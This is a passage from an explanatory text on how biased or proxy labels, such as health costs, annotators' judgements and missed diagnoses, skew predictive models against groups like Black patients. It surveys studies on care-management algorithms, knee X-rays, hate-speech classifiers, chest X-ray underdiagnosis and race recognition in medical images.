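Both results hold because the health system spent less on Black patients who were equally ill. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than other patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than those with the same specific conditions. They had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. The researchers suggest possible reasons including transport, the demands of work and childcare, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients, but they did not measure how much each contributes.

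Simpler comparisons would not have revealed the problem. Black patients had 58% more chronic illnesses than White patients, which raised their average cost, but only by 12% ($8,442 against $7,540). They also made up 17.7% of the patients above the 97th-percentile cut-off, compared with 11.9% of the whole sample, so someone who looked only at those percentages might have concluded that the algorithm favoured Black patients.

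Obermeyer and colleagues simulated swaps to estimate how many places the bias affected. They replaced a White patient above the cut-off with a Black patient below it if the Black patient had more chronic conditions, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients above the cut-off rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A better model probably could not achieve this in practice, because the swaps used illnesses recorded in the year after the score was calculated.

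### Why accurate cost prediction had to be biased on illness

Suppose that an illness costs k_A on average in group A and k_B in group B. If the model's cost predictions are calibrated within each group, people with a score of s have an average cost of s. Their average number of illnesses is then s/k_A in group A and s/k_B in group B. At any given score, the ratio between the groups is

(s/k_B) / (s/k_A) = k_A / k_B

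The score cancels out, so at $2,000 per illness for A and $1,600 for B, members of B have 1.25 times as many illnesses as members of A at every score, however much data the developers collect. (The measured ratio at the hospital's cut-off was 4.8/3.8, or 1.26.) Real costs are not strictly proportional to the number of illnesses, but as long as one group costs less at the same level of illness, a model that is right about cost in both groups must be wrong about need in at least one of them.

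Leaving race out of the inputs may or may not help. Suppose a model's only input is the number of illnesses each patient has. It predicts the same cost for everybody with four illnesses, which is too low for members of A and too high for members of B. But it ranks everyone in order of illness, which is the ranking required for the programme. If developers add group membership as an input, training corrects the errors in cost, and members of B fall below equally ill members of A in the ranking.

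Mhasawade and colleagues found this effect in artificial records that Obermeyer's team had released to mimic the confidential originals. They first trained a model to predict costs without using race. At the same score, Black patients had lower costs than White patients but more chronic conditions. Adding race to the model widened this gap in illness, even though it made costs approximately equal and so looked fairer.

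The commercial algorithm had no race input but still reproduced the difference in spending, so its other inputs must have contained enough information to predict that difference. Past costs are a likely source. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) used the same artificial records to train two models to predict cost, one with all 150 inputs and the other with only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past costs and demographic details. They then counted the patients each model would have enrolled who had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. The smaller model enrolled more of these patients at every programme size, and it also enrolled more Black patients.

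They also prove a general rule for when leaving out an input helps, assuming that the prediction is linear in that input. Dropping the input reduces the squared error on the real outcome if, among people with the same values of all the other inputs, it is correlated with the proxy and the real outcome in opposite directions, or if it predicts the proxy but is uncorrelated with the real outcome. Past bills may come close to the second case. If two patients are equally ill, the one who saw more specialists last year will probably cost more next year without being any sicker. When the proxy differs from the real outcome only by independent random noise, more inputs generally help, as most developers expect.

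The rule is hard to apply. Checking it requires some knowledge of the real outcome, and developers usually choose a proxy because they lack that knowledge.

### Why a test on the same label finds nothing wrong

Developers normally test a model by holding back some records and comparing its predictions with the labels in those records. If the labels are costs, the test measures errors in predicting costs. A model that predicted every patient's cost exactly would have perfect calibration in both groups and an AUC of 1 for identifying expensive patients. Under that model, members of B would still need five illnesses where members of A need four.

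According to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*, UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum developed the algorithm, defended it by saying that researchers had validated the model as "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". This was true, but the study's objection was to the choice of cost as the outcome to predict.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, argue that mismeasured proxies are harder to detect than other sources of algorithmic bias. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a guide for health organisations, warn that no basic automated check will reveal a mismatch between what a model predicts and what it should predict. They recommend first writing down the ideal target, then finding the best available measures of it and comparing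 those measures across groups at each score. Developers still use checks that cannot find this mismatch. *Prediction of non emergent acute care utilization and cost* (2024) describes models for patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. Its bias checks included comparing predicted and observed costs by race, which can detect errors in predicting cost but not unequal spending on equally ill people.

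Testing a model against the same kind of label it was trained on can also lead developers to choose the wrong model. In *The Label Is Not the Disease*, Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026) used data from UK Biobank, a research project that tested every participant's blood when they joined, whether or not a doctor would have ordered a test. Among people with no record of anaemia, they trained one model to predict anaemia in that blood test and another to predict whether a diagnosis would appear in the person's records within five years. Compared with the model trained on blood tests, the model trained on diagnoses had an AUC 0.06 higher for predicting later diagnoses but 0.08 lower for predicting anaemia in the blood test. Developers who had only the diagnosis records would therefore have picked the model that was worse at finding anaemia.

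A measure from outside the training labels needs to be reasonably precise as well as unbiased. In simulations, Mhasawade and colleagues compared two unbiased proxies, one much noisier than the other. Both showed that a model was unfair on the real outcome, but the gap between groups looked smaller on the noisier proxy. A small gap on a noisy measure is therefore weak evidence that a model is fair.

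### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models of their own to find out how much the choice of label mattered. The models used the same inputs, again without race, and the same training procedure, and differed only in the label. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. They trained the models on two thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The table describes the patients each model placed above the 97th percentile.

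| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was best at finding the outcome on which it was trained, but the differences in accuracy were modest compared with the difference in who was selected. Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the group. (The cost model's 14.1% differs from the commercial algorithm's 17.7% partly because the researchers trained their version on this hospital's patients instead of a national dataset.)

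Doctors could in principle have corrected the scores, since they decided whether most patients would be enrolled. UnitedHealth made this argument too. Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* quotes the company describing the score as one of many pieces of information, with the doctor's knowledge of the patient being the most important.

The enrolment records give this argument little support. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had enrolled the same number of people at each score but picked them at random, 18.3% would have been Black. If it had picked the patients with the worst predicted health at each score, the figure would have been 26.9%. The doctors therefore closed about a tenth of the gap between random choice and choice by predicted health, and the difference from random choice was not statistically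 significant (P = 0.83). They didn't select sicker patients overall, either. The enrolled patients accounted for 3.3% of all active chronic conditions, compared with 3.4% under random choice and 6.4% under choice by predicted health. These comparisons are limited because enrolment also depended on administrative factors that the simulations could not include.

After completing the study, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on a national dataset of 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. By one measure, Black patients in this dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, keeping the same patients, inputs and training process. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions. That is a reduction of 84% by the paper's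 counts, although a summary by Chicago Booth, Mullainathan's business school, gives 86%.

The improvement is large, but some of it follows from how the researchers measured bias, because they counted chronic conditions and the new label included a prediction of health. The experiment shows that changing the label can remove most of the gap measured this way without any new statistical method, but it can't show how much of the gap in patients' actual need would remain.

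### Is cost a legitimate target?

Whether cost is a proxy depends on what the user wants to predict. If an insurer is only forecasting next year's budget, cost is the outcome that matters, and a model that predicts it accurately for every group serves that purpose. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that cost was a reasonable choice for care management as well, since one aim of the programme is to save money and the most expensive patients might benefit most. Cost is also well measured and easy to obtain from insurance claims. The Society of Actuaries, a professional body, had evaluated ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost.

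But a patient can be expensive without offering any opportunity to save money. Extra nursing may do little to reduce the cost of a planned operation, for example. According to the evidence that Obermeyer and colleagues cite, care management saves money mainly by preventing the sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, while increasing spending on primary care and help at home. If so, a hospital that wants to save money should look for patients with avoidable costs. The top group chosen by the model trained on avoidable costs accounted for 21.5% of those costs, compared with 18.7% for the total-cost model, and was 21.0% Black instead of 14.1%. The illness model's top group accounted for 18.2%, so ranking patients by illness would have captured almost as much of the avoidable costs as ranking them by total cost.

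None of the three labels measures how much a patient would benefit from the programme. Measuring that would require comparing similar patients with and without the programme. Health systems instead assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and the study relies on the same assumption when it uses illness as the standard.

Cynthia Burghard, an industry analyst quoted by Fierce Healthcare, pointed out that the study covered a single academic medical centre, a concern that the manufacturer's own analysis of 3.7 million patients largely resolves. She also asked whether the fault lay in the tool or in how the hospital used it. That is a fair question, because the same score could be harmless in a budget forecast, but the hospital was using it for the purpose that health systems commonly have in mind when they buy such tools.

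### Diagnoses are proxies too

A count of chronic conditions is a proxy too, just as cost is. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues acknowledge that a patient has to see a doctor before anyone can record a diagnosis, so barriers to care also affect this label. If Black patients were less likely than equally ill White patients to receive a diagnosis, the real difference in illness at the 97th percentile would be larger than the recorded averages of 4.8 and 3.8 chronic conditions suggest, and a model trained on diagnoses would still rank Black patients too low. Blood tests and blood pressure readings depend less on a doctor's judgement, but hospitals have them only for people who come in.

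Jeong and colleagues could measure how much the records miss, because UK Biobank had tested every participant. Among participants whose blood results were in the range for diabetes, 19% had no record of the condition. The figure was 32% for chronic kidney disease and 62% for anaemia. One abnormal result is not a diagnosis, and a doctor may decide that a borderline value does not need one. For anaemia, the gap was larger among white people, since only 36% of those with results in the disease range already had a record of it, compared with 57% of non-white people. These patients were in the British health system, so the result doesn't show which way diagnoses err in US hospitals, but it is a reason to measure the direction of the error instead of assuming it.

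The *Playbook* describes one way to get a better label. A health organisation wanted to find people with poorly controlled blood sugar. The usual approach would have treated everyone without a high test result as healthy, including people who had never taken the test. The organisation instead trained its model only on patients who had taken the test, used it to score everyone else, and planned to send home-testing kits to those with the highest scores. In preliminary results, these people were disproportionately patients of colour and residents of poorer neighbourhoods. The first predictions depend on untested people resembling tested people with similar records, but the kits provide a way to check this.

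### Changes since 2019

Within days of the study's publication, New York's financial and health departments wrote to UnitedHealth. Their letter, dated 25 October 2019, asked the company to show that the product, Impact Pro, was not discriminatory or to stop using it. By then the manufacturer was working with the researchers, who were not paid for the work, on better measures of health for a future version.

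Later work has moved towards checking labels before anyone deploys a model. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues reported in 2021 that they had found the same cost problem with other partners, and similar problems in other tools. Emergency departments use a triage score that depends partly on the resources a patient will probably consume, which vary by race and insurance even among equally ill people. In 2025, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* proposed a metric for comparing possible labels, based on how readily a model can learn from each group's data. Among high-risk patients, the metric differed between Black and White patients by 0.47 when the label was total cost. When the label was active chronic conditions, the difference was not statistically significant, though the 95% confidence interval, from −0.04 to 0.16, does not rule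 out a small one. The method ranks only the labels that developers propose, so they still need to include a good one.

According to *The Dangers of Algorithm Bias*, an article by the health company MOBE, the National Committee for Quality Assurance, which accredits US health plans, now instructs plans in its standards to test their AI systems rigorously and to make sure that the data are representative and the algorithms fair. Whether such tests would catch a biased proxy depends on what the plans compare the scores with. A model trained on representative records to predict cost would pass a check of its data, and it would also pass a check of its accuracy if the plan compared its predictions with actual costs.

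## When labels carry human judgements

Many labels record an opinion rather than a fact such as the amount paid on a hospital bill. Examples include a radiologist's grade for an X-ray and an annotator's view of whether a message is offensive. A diagnosis also depends on judgement, because it appears in the records only if a doctor decided to look for the disease. Doctors' decisions can also reach a model through its inputs, because patient records include the tests doctors order as well as measurements such as blood pressure.

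### Radiologists' grades and patients' reports

In the United States, Black patients with osteoarthritis of the knee report more pain than other patients. Radiologists grade how severe the disease looks on an X-ray, using a scale from 0 to 4 that doctors developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients have somewhat worse grades on average, but they report more pain even than other patients with the same grade. Either something outside the knee, such as stress, adds to their pain, or something in the knee causes pain that the grade doesn't measure.

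In 2021 a team of US researchers tested these explanations by changing the label. They trained a neural network on knee X-rays from 2,877 patients to predict the pain score each patient had reported on a 100-point questionnaire, then tested it on another 1,295 patients. Black patients in the test group scored 10.6 points worse than the others. Adjusting for the radiologists' grades reduced the gap to 9.7 points, so the grades accounted for only 9% of it. Adjusting for the network's predictions instead reduced the gap to 6.1 points, so the predictions accounted for 43%.

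Both measures describe the same X-rays, so the network's advantage can't come from better images. It also can't come from facts about patients' jobs, stress or medical history, which were not among its inputs. The important difference was that the network was trained mainly to predict patients' pain. It also had to predict radiologists' grades and 18 other features they had recorded, a secondary task meant to steer it towards medically relevant details. When the team trained the same type of network to predict the grades instead of pain, its predictions closely matched them (R² = 0.87, where 1 is perfect). A model trained that way would have missed most of what the grades miss, and testing it against other grades would have revealed little wrong with it.

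The researchers checked other explanations for the network's advantage over the grades. An X-ray can reveal a patient's race, so the network might simply have learned to predict more pain for Black patients. But its predictions also tracked pain better than the grades did within each racial group. The network's finer scale didn't explain the advantage either. When its predictions were reduced to five levels, they still explained 4.5 times as much of the racial gap in pain as the grades did.

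The mix of patients in the training data mattered as well as the label. When the team removed all Black patients from the training data, the network's predictions explained 2.3 times as much of the gap as the grades did, compared with an average of 4.9 times for training sets of the same size that included Black patients. The predictions were also weak for individuals, accounting for 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grades. The team could not tell which features of the knee the network was using.

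Grades influence who gets a knee replacement. The researchers simulated a rule that required both severe pain and an X-ray graded as severe. When they replaced the grade with the network's score, while rating the same number of knees as severe, the share of Black patients' knees that qualified rose from 11% to 22%.

### Annotators and offensive language

Offensiveness has no direct measure comparable to a patient's own report of pain, so developers train moderation tools on the opinions of paid annotators, who often see only the text, with no information about its author. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that the resulting models penalise African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans. One public tool gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6%, but gave 95% to "I saw his ass yesterday", which speakers of the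 dialect understand as harmless.

The researchers examined two widely used collections of tweets. In one, the probability that a tweet was in African American English correlated with the label "offensive" at 0.42. In the other, it correlated with the label "abusive" at 0.35. These correlations alone don't prove that the annotators were biased, because the tweets may have differed in other ways. For example, the people who built the first collection started by searching for terms from a hate-speech database.

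A classifier trained on the first collection wrongly marked 46% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in English typical of white users. Tweets counted as inoffensive if the annotators had not labelled them offensive, so these errors are in addition to any the annotators made. The classifier's overall accuracy was still higher for African American English, at 94% against 88%, probably because the annotators had marked most of those tweets as offensive and the classifier usually matched their labels.

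To test how annotators contributed to this, Sap and colleagues asked new annotators to rate 1,351 tweets. Some saw only the tweet, some also saw its likely dialect, and others received a prompt to consider the author's likely race. The researchers scored "no" as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1. Either the dialect information or the race prompt lowered the average from 0.55 to 0.44 when annotators judged whether a tweet in African American English could offend anyone. When they judged whether it offended them personally, only the race prompt made a significant difference, lowering the average from 0.33 to 0.25.

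The words were identical in every version, so the labels depended partly on what annotators knew about the author. The experiment can't show which ratings were right. Of the annotators, 75% were white, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. Labels also depend on annotators' own beliefs. The review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2022 study in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

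### When annotators disagree

Datasets often keep only the answer that most annotators gave. Suppose 60% of available annotators consider an expression offensive, while the other 40%, including most of the people who use it, do not. A majority of three randomly chosen annotators will call it offensive about 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 will do so about 98% of the time. Adding annotators from the same pool makes the label more consistent but removes the minority's view almost completely.

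In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) compared toxicity ratings from annotators who belonged to the group a post was about (insiders) with ratings from annotators who did not (outsiders). They collected ratings of 6,822 posts about eight groups, most with an invented conversation around them. Insiders and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. Outsiders gave higher ratings than insiders to posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, but lower ratings to posts about Asian people. If insiders' opinions are the standard, as Suvarna and colleagues propose, telling all annotators to be more lenient would improve the labels for some groups and worsen them for others.

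Developers can instead keep annotators' disagreement in the training data. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) describes two ways to do this: training on the proportion of annotators who chose each label, or predicting each annotator's answer separately. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, tried both on HateXplain, a collection of posts that annotators had sorted into hateful, offensive and normal. A model trained on majority votes and one trained on proportions were each about 80% accurate on posts where annotators agreed and about 58% accurate where they disagreed. Some gap is unavoidable, since no single answer can match people who disagree. The model that predicted annotators separately had a larger gap, 28 points, but when it was wrong about borderline posts its confidence averaged 0.495, against 0.710 for the majority-vote model, which would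 make its mistakes easier to catch.

Using a language model as the annotator doesn't avoid the problem. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, gave 19 models pairs of texts with the same content, one in Standard American English and the other in African American English. Eighteen models labelled the African American English version toxic more often, with an average difference of 9 percentage points across all 19. All 19 were less likely to label it professional, by an average of 77 percentage points. The toxicity test used only 20 pairs of messages. However, the models came from nine organisations in the United States, Europe and China, so switching suppliers is unlikely to solve the problem.

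### Cases that nobody diagnosed

A label can also be wrong because nobody examined the person. A patient with no recorded diagnosis usually counts as healthy in a database. Suppose 20% of people in each of two groups have a disease, and doctors diagnose 90% of cases in group A but only 60% in group B.

| Per 1,000 people | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 200 | 200 |
| Ill and diagnosed | 180 | 120 |
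| Ill but recorded as healthy | 20 | 80 |
| Recorded rate of disease | 18% | 12% |

A model that fits these records perfectly predicts an average risk for group B that is a third lower than for group A, although the groups are equally ill. If group is the model's only input, a clinic that invites everyone with a predicted risk above 15% for a check-up will invite all of group A and nobody from group B.

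More records would only make the estimate of 12% more precise. The recorded rate is the true rate multiplied by the share of cases that doctors diagnose, so dividing 12% by 0.6 would give the true rate. But the records don't include that share. If the true rate were 12% and doctors found every case, the records would look the same.

Leaving group membership out of the inputs can help if the other inputs don't reveal it. With equally large groups, the model would then predict 15% for everyone, which is too low. Jones and Glocker tested a similar situation with medical images by changing a random 25% of one group's positive training labels to negative, then testing the models on correct labels. Where classifiers could not easily tell the two groups apart (an AUC below 0.9), the false labels caused no significant loss of accuracy, because the model could apply what it learned from the other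 group's correct labels. As the groups became easier to tell apart, the mislabelled group's accuracy fell further.

Recovering the missing 0.6 requires another source of information. Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues (2026) use a disease's stage at diagnosis in *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models*. If a disease only gets worse, and doctors mostly find it late in one group, they have probably been missing that group's early cases.

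Their method uses a hidden Markov model, which describes something that moves between unobserved states and leaves partial evidence at each step. Here the hidden state is whether a person truly has no disease, early disease or late disease. In each period the person may get worse, and the record shows a negative test, an early-stage positive, a late-stage positive or no test. For any rates of progression and testing, the researchers can calculate the probability of a person's record by adding up the probabilities of every course of illness that could have produced it. They then search for the rates that make the whole set of records most probable.

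For each undiagnosed person in the less-tested group, the fitted model estimates the probability that doctors would have diagnosed them if that group had been tested as often as a better-monitored one. The researchers use these probabilities to draw new labels for the undiagnosed people, keep the existing diagnoses, and train an ordinary prediction model on the result. If group A were the reference group in the example above, a perfect correction would raise group B's rate from 12% to 18%, but not to 20%, because doctors miss some cases in group A too.

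All of this depends on strong assumptions:

- The disease never improves, and the chance of moving from early to late disease is the same for everyone in every period.
- Tests are always right.
- Testing rates stay constant over time and depend only on a person's group and stage of disease.
- Doctors test people with late disease equally often in both groups.

Equal progression is especially important because a late diagnosis can result from either infrequent testing or faster disease progression, and the two are hard to tell apart in the records.

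Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues simulated 50,000 patients, with doctors testing early cases half as often in one group as in the other. They divided the number of diagnoses that equal testing would have produced by the number each model predicted, so 1 is ideal and a higher ratio means the model predicted too few cases. In the less-tested group, the ordinary model's ratio was 1.34. Leaving out group membership lowered it only to 1.30, because another input was correlated with membership. The corrected model's ratio was 1.01.

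The correction was less accurate when the assumptions were false. When tests missed 10% of early cases and 5% of late ones, the ratio was 1.20. The method then estimated the chance of progression at 65% per period instead of the true 10%. When the disease progressed faster in the less-tested group, the method overcorrected and the ratio was 0.90.

The researchers also applied the method to chronic kidney disease in 123,460 UK Biobank participants. Diabetes affected testing most, multiplying the odds of a urine test in any six months by about ten. Among people without diabetes, the correction changed the ratio from 1.55 to 1.01. This result is weaker evidence than the simulations, because the same hidden Markov model produced both the corrected training labels and the cases used to judge the result. But the model's estimate that doctors had diagnosed 58% of cases after five years agrees with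 earlier British research. The model also estimated that doctors tested women less often than men, and non-White people more often than White people. The researchers suggest that other illnesses missing from their model may explain the racial difference.

### The dispute over chest X-rays

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained models on three public collections totalling 707,626 images. They focused on the label "no finding", which means the radiology report mentions none of the listed diseases. They counted a patient as underdiagnosed if the label showed a disease but the model predicted "no finding".

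In MIMIC-CXR, the only one of the three collections that records race and insurance, underdiagnosis rates were higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid. Women and younger patients also had the highest rates in CheXpert. In the NIH collection, men and patients over 80 had the highest rates, although few of its patients were that old. Groups with more underdiagnosis generally had less overdiagnosis, in which the model predicts disease in someone whose label is "no finding". The researchers argued that random noise would have raised both rates, so the models must be selectively classifying these patients as healthy. They also warned that the labels, which came from clinical records, might already contain the same bias.

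Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) replied in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* that biased labels would make the test itself unreliable. The original study had split each collection at random, so its test labels had the same faults as its training labels. The example below illustrates the problem with two models for groups A and B from earlier. One model reproduces the records exactly, and the other is always right about who is ill.

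| Model and type of error | Judged by | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduces the records: ill people it calls healthy | Records | 0% | 0% |
| Reproduces the records: ill people it calls healthy | Facts | 10% | 40% |
| Always right: healthy people it calls ill | Records | 2% | 9% |
| Always right: healthy people it calls ill | Facts | 0% | 0% |

When the models are judged by the records, the biased model looks fair and the perfect model appears to overdiagnose group B, because 80 of the 880 people in that group recorded as healthy are actually ill. However, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found less overdiagnosis in the underserved groups, so missed diagnoses in the test labels can't by themselves explain their results.

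Another objection in the reply fits the results better. The groups differed in age and in how often they were healthy, but the study used a single threshold for everyone. In CheXpert, 7% to 9% of White, Asian and Black women over 40 were labelled "no finding", compared with 14% to 21% of those under 40. A model that has learned this difference gives younger women higher scores for "no finding". With a single threshold, it will then miss illness in more younger women and raise fewer false alarms for healthy ones, even if every label is correct.

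The remedy depends on what causes the bias. Bernhardt and colleagues say that developers can correct for differences in age or disease rates by reweighting the data or adjusting thresholds, but that unequal mislabelling requires new labels. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had already objected that separate thresholds require knowing each patient's group and are hard to estimate for small groups. They also argued that equal underdiagnosis rates are desirable even when disease rates differ, since a patient wrongly declared healthy may go untreated whatever the disease rate in their group. Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) published a second critique, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, in the same journal.

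Later studies have not settled how much of the gap comes from doctors' missed diagnoses. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) reports that radiologists disagreed about CheXpert images at similar rates in every group, and concludes that noisy labels are probably not a major cause. But comparing radiologists with each other can't detect an error they all make, such as relying on a grading scale that misses a source of pain. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* found large gaps in a newer kind of model, including a difference of about 20 points in underdiagnosis between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. The gaps are therefore unlikely to come from a quirk of the older models, but the labels could still be wrong. New expert readings of the test images, or confirmed outcomes for the patients, would be better evidence.

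### A doctor's action as an input

Even with correct labels, a model can learn doctors' judgements from its inputs. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and orders a blood test for lactate. The order enters the patient's record at once, so a model that updates the patient's predicted risk a minute later can raise it before the laboratory has measured anything. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* that the order was available at the time of prediction, so using it isn't data leakage. Data leakage means giving a model information from after that time. But a hospital that wants a warning before doctors suspect sepsis can't rely on the order.

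Suppose doctors suspect sepsis in 80% of patients who have it and 10% of those who don't, and order the test for 90% of the patients they suspect and 5% of the rest. Orders then exist for 73% of patients with sepsis and 13.5% of those without. Yang and colleagues prove that this difference is the product of two others:

(0.80 − 0.10) × (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.595

So the order is informative only if doctors' suspicions are informative and their orders follow those suspicions. They also prove that if the order adds nothing about the illness beyond the doctor's suspicion and the model's other inputs, neither does the model's prediction. Such a model might still usefully pass one doctor's concern on to another. But it could have an AUC of 1 and raise every alarm hours before the hospital records the diagnosis, yet always after a doctor has noticed the problem.

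This shortcut can put one group at a disadvantage. Suppose sepsis affects 20% of patients in two equally large groups, and doctors suspect it in 80% of the cases in the first group but 50% in the second, with the other rates unchanged. Among patients without an order, about 7% in the first group and 13% in the second have sepsis. A model that uses only the order gives all of them a risk of about 10%, which is too low for the second group.

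Real models vary in how much they depend on such clues. Yang and colleagues cite a study of about 42.9 million hospital stays in which models that used only administrative data and staff activity, with no vital signs, laboratory results or notes, came close to the published results of models that used full records. They also describe tests of a sepsis model from Epic, a US maker of hospital record software. An early version had an AUC of 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When researchers excluded predictions made after the first sign that doctors were planning treatment, the AUC fell to 0.47, no better than chance. When other researchers tested an updated version and excluded predictions made after the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUC fell only from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90. These comparisons don't measure exactly how much a model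 owes to doctors' suspicions, because excluding later predictions also changes the mix of patients in the test, and doctors may have suspected sepsis before they ordered anything.

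## How a model infers group membership and enlarges a skew

Developers often try to prevent unequal treatment by deleting race or sex from a model's inputs. This approach, known as "fairness through unawareness", usually fails because other inputs reveal the group. A first name often indicates a person's sex, and browsing history can too. The care-management algorithm had no race input, but it still reproduced the difference in spending between Black and White patients.

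Several features can together reveal group membership even if each is a weak predictor alone. Suppose a record has 11 yes-or-no entries, each of them "yes" for 70% of group B and 30% of group A, and the entries are independent within each group. If the groups are equally large, guessing from one entry is right 70% of the time, but guessing from the majority of all 11 is right 92% of the time. Deleting two entries only lowers this to 90%.

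### Race in medical images

It is hard to keep a model from inferring group membership from medical images, because nobody knows what to delete from them. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which radiologists generally assume an X-ray can't reveal. The AUC was between 0.91 and 0.98 on chest X-rays from a different collection than the training images. It was 0.81 for mammograms and as high as 0.96 for chest CT scans.

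The researchers tested several explanations for how a model could predict race from X-rays. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and the diagnoses attached to the X-rays reached at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65, compared with more than 0.95 for models using the images. Removing the brightest parts of the X-rays, which show bone, made little difference.

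The information about race was also spread across the X-ray. In most cases, one ninth of the image was enough to predict race almost as well as the whole. The networks did better than chance even on images reduced to 4 by 4 pixels. They also did well on images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team couldn't tell they were X-rays. Gichoya and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to make an imaging model "colorblind" by removing racial information.

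This may not apply to every kind of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that models could predict age and sex accurately from ultrasound videos of the heart, including videos from another institution. Predictions of race were less accurate, did not transfer well, and seemed to depend on other differences between the groups of patients.

A model that can recognise race does not necessarily use it to diagnose disease. Gichoya and colleagues suspect that diagnostic models do use race, but they base this on earlier reports of unequal performance and did not find any new disparities.

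### When a model uses group membership

Training favours using group membership only if doing so reduces the loss. Knowing a patient's sex doesn't help a model predict the label if men and women with similar X-rays are equally likely to have a positive one. It does help if doctors have missed more cases in women, because women are then less likely to have a positive label than men with similar X-rays.

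Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, tested this on 11 combinations of medical dataset and patient attribute. As in the image experiment described earlier, they compared models trained on the original labels with models trained on partly false ones. To measure how much information about the patient's group each model had kept, they froze the network and retrained only its last layer to predict the group. Models trained on partly false labels kept more of this information when the images revealed the group more clearly. Models trained on the original labels showed no significant relationship, although 11 combinations are too few to rule out a weak one.

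The effect of mislabelled data depends on whether the model can recognise a patient's group. Suppose some patients' images indicate a 60% chance of disease in both group A and group B, but a quarter of the positive cases in B are mislabelled as negative. The recorded rate among these patients is then 60% in A and 45% in B. A model that recognises the group predicts these rates, so with a threshold of 50% it misses all of these cases in B. A model that can't recognise the group predicts 52.5% for everyone if the groups are equally large, and it catches the cases in both. But if B makes up 90% of the data, that model predicts 46.5% and misses the cases in both groups. Comparing the groups' true positive rates would not reveal this problem, because the gap between them is zero.

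*Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (Stanley, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in mammograms, using models that classified breast tissue as dense or not dense. The researchers grouped patients either by the manufacturer of the imaging machine or at random. A network could identify the manufacturer perfectly but could not identify the random groups at all. In one group at a time, the researchers relabelled 30% of the patients in the less extreme of two dense categories as not dense.

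When the errors affected Fujifilm machines, which produced 2.7% of the images, the true positive rate for those images fell from 0.923 to 0.750. The rates for the other two manufacturers changed by less than 0.01. When the same kind of error affected one random group, every group's rate changed by less than 0.01.

These results depended on choosing the threshold with correct labels. The researchers set it so that 10% of the images without dense tissue would cause false alarms. When the label errors affected images from Hologic machines, which produced 89% of all the images, the true positive rate for Hologic was 0.898 with a threshold chosen on correct labels but 0.518 with one chosen on faulty labels. If a dense image is mislabeled as not dense, flagging it counts as a false alarm, so the threshold has to rise to bring the measured rate back to 10%.

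### Removing a group compared with mislabelling it

In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of missing people and wrong labels on eight pairs of dataset and attribute. They introduced these faults into the training and validation data but not the test data. In one set of experiments they removed some or all of the disadvantaged group, and in another they kept the group but changed some or all of its positive labels to negative. They trained each model ten times, without giving it group membership as an input.

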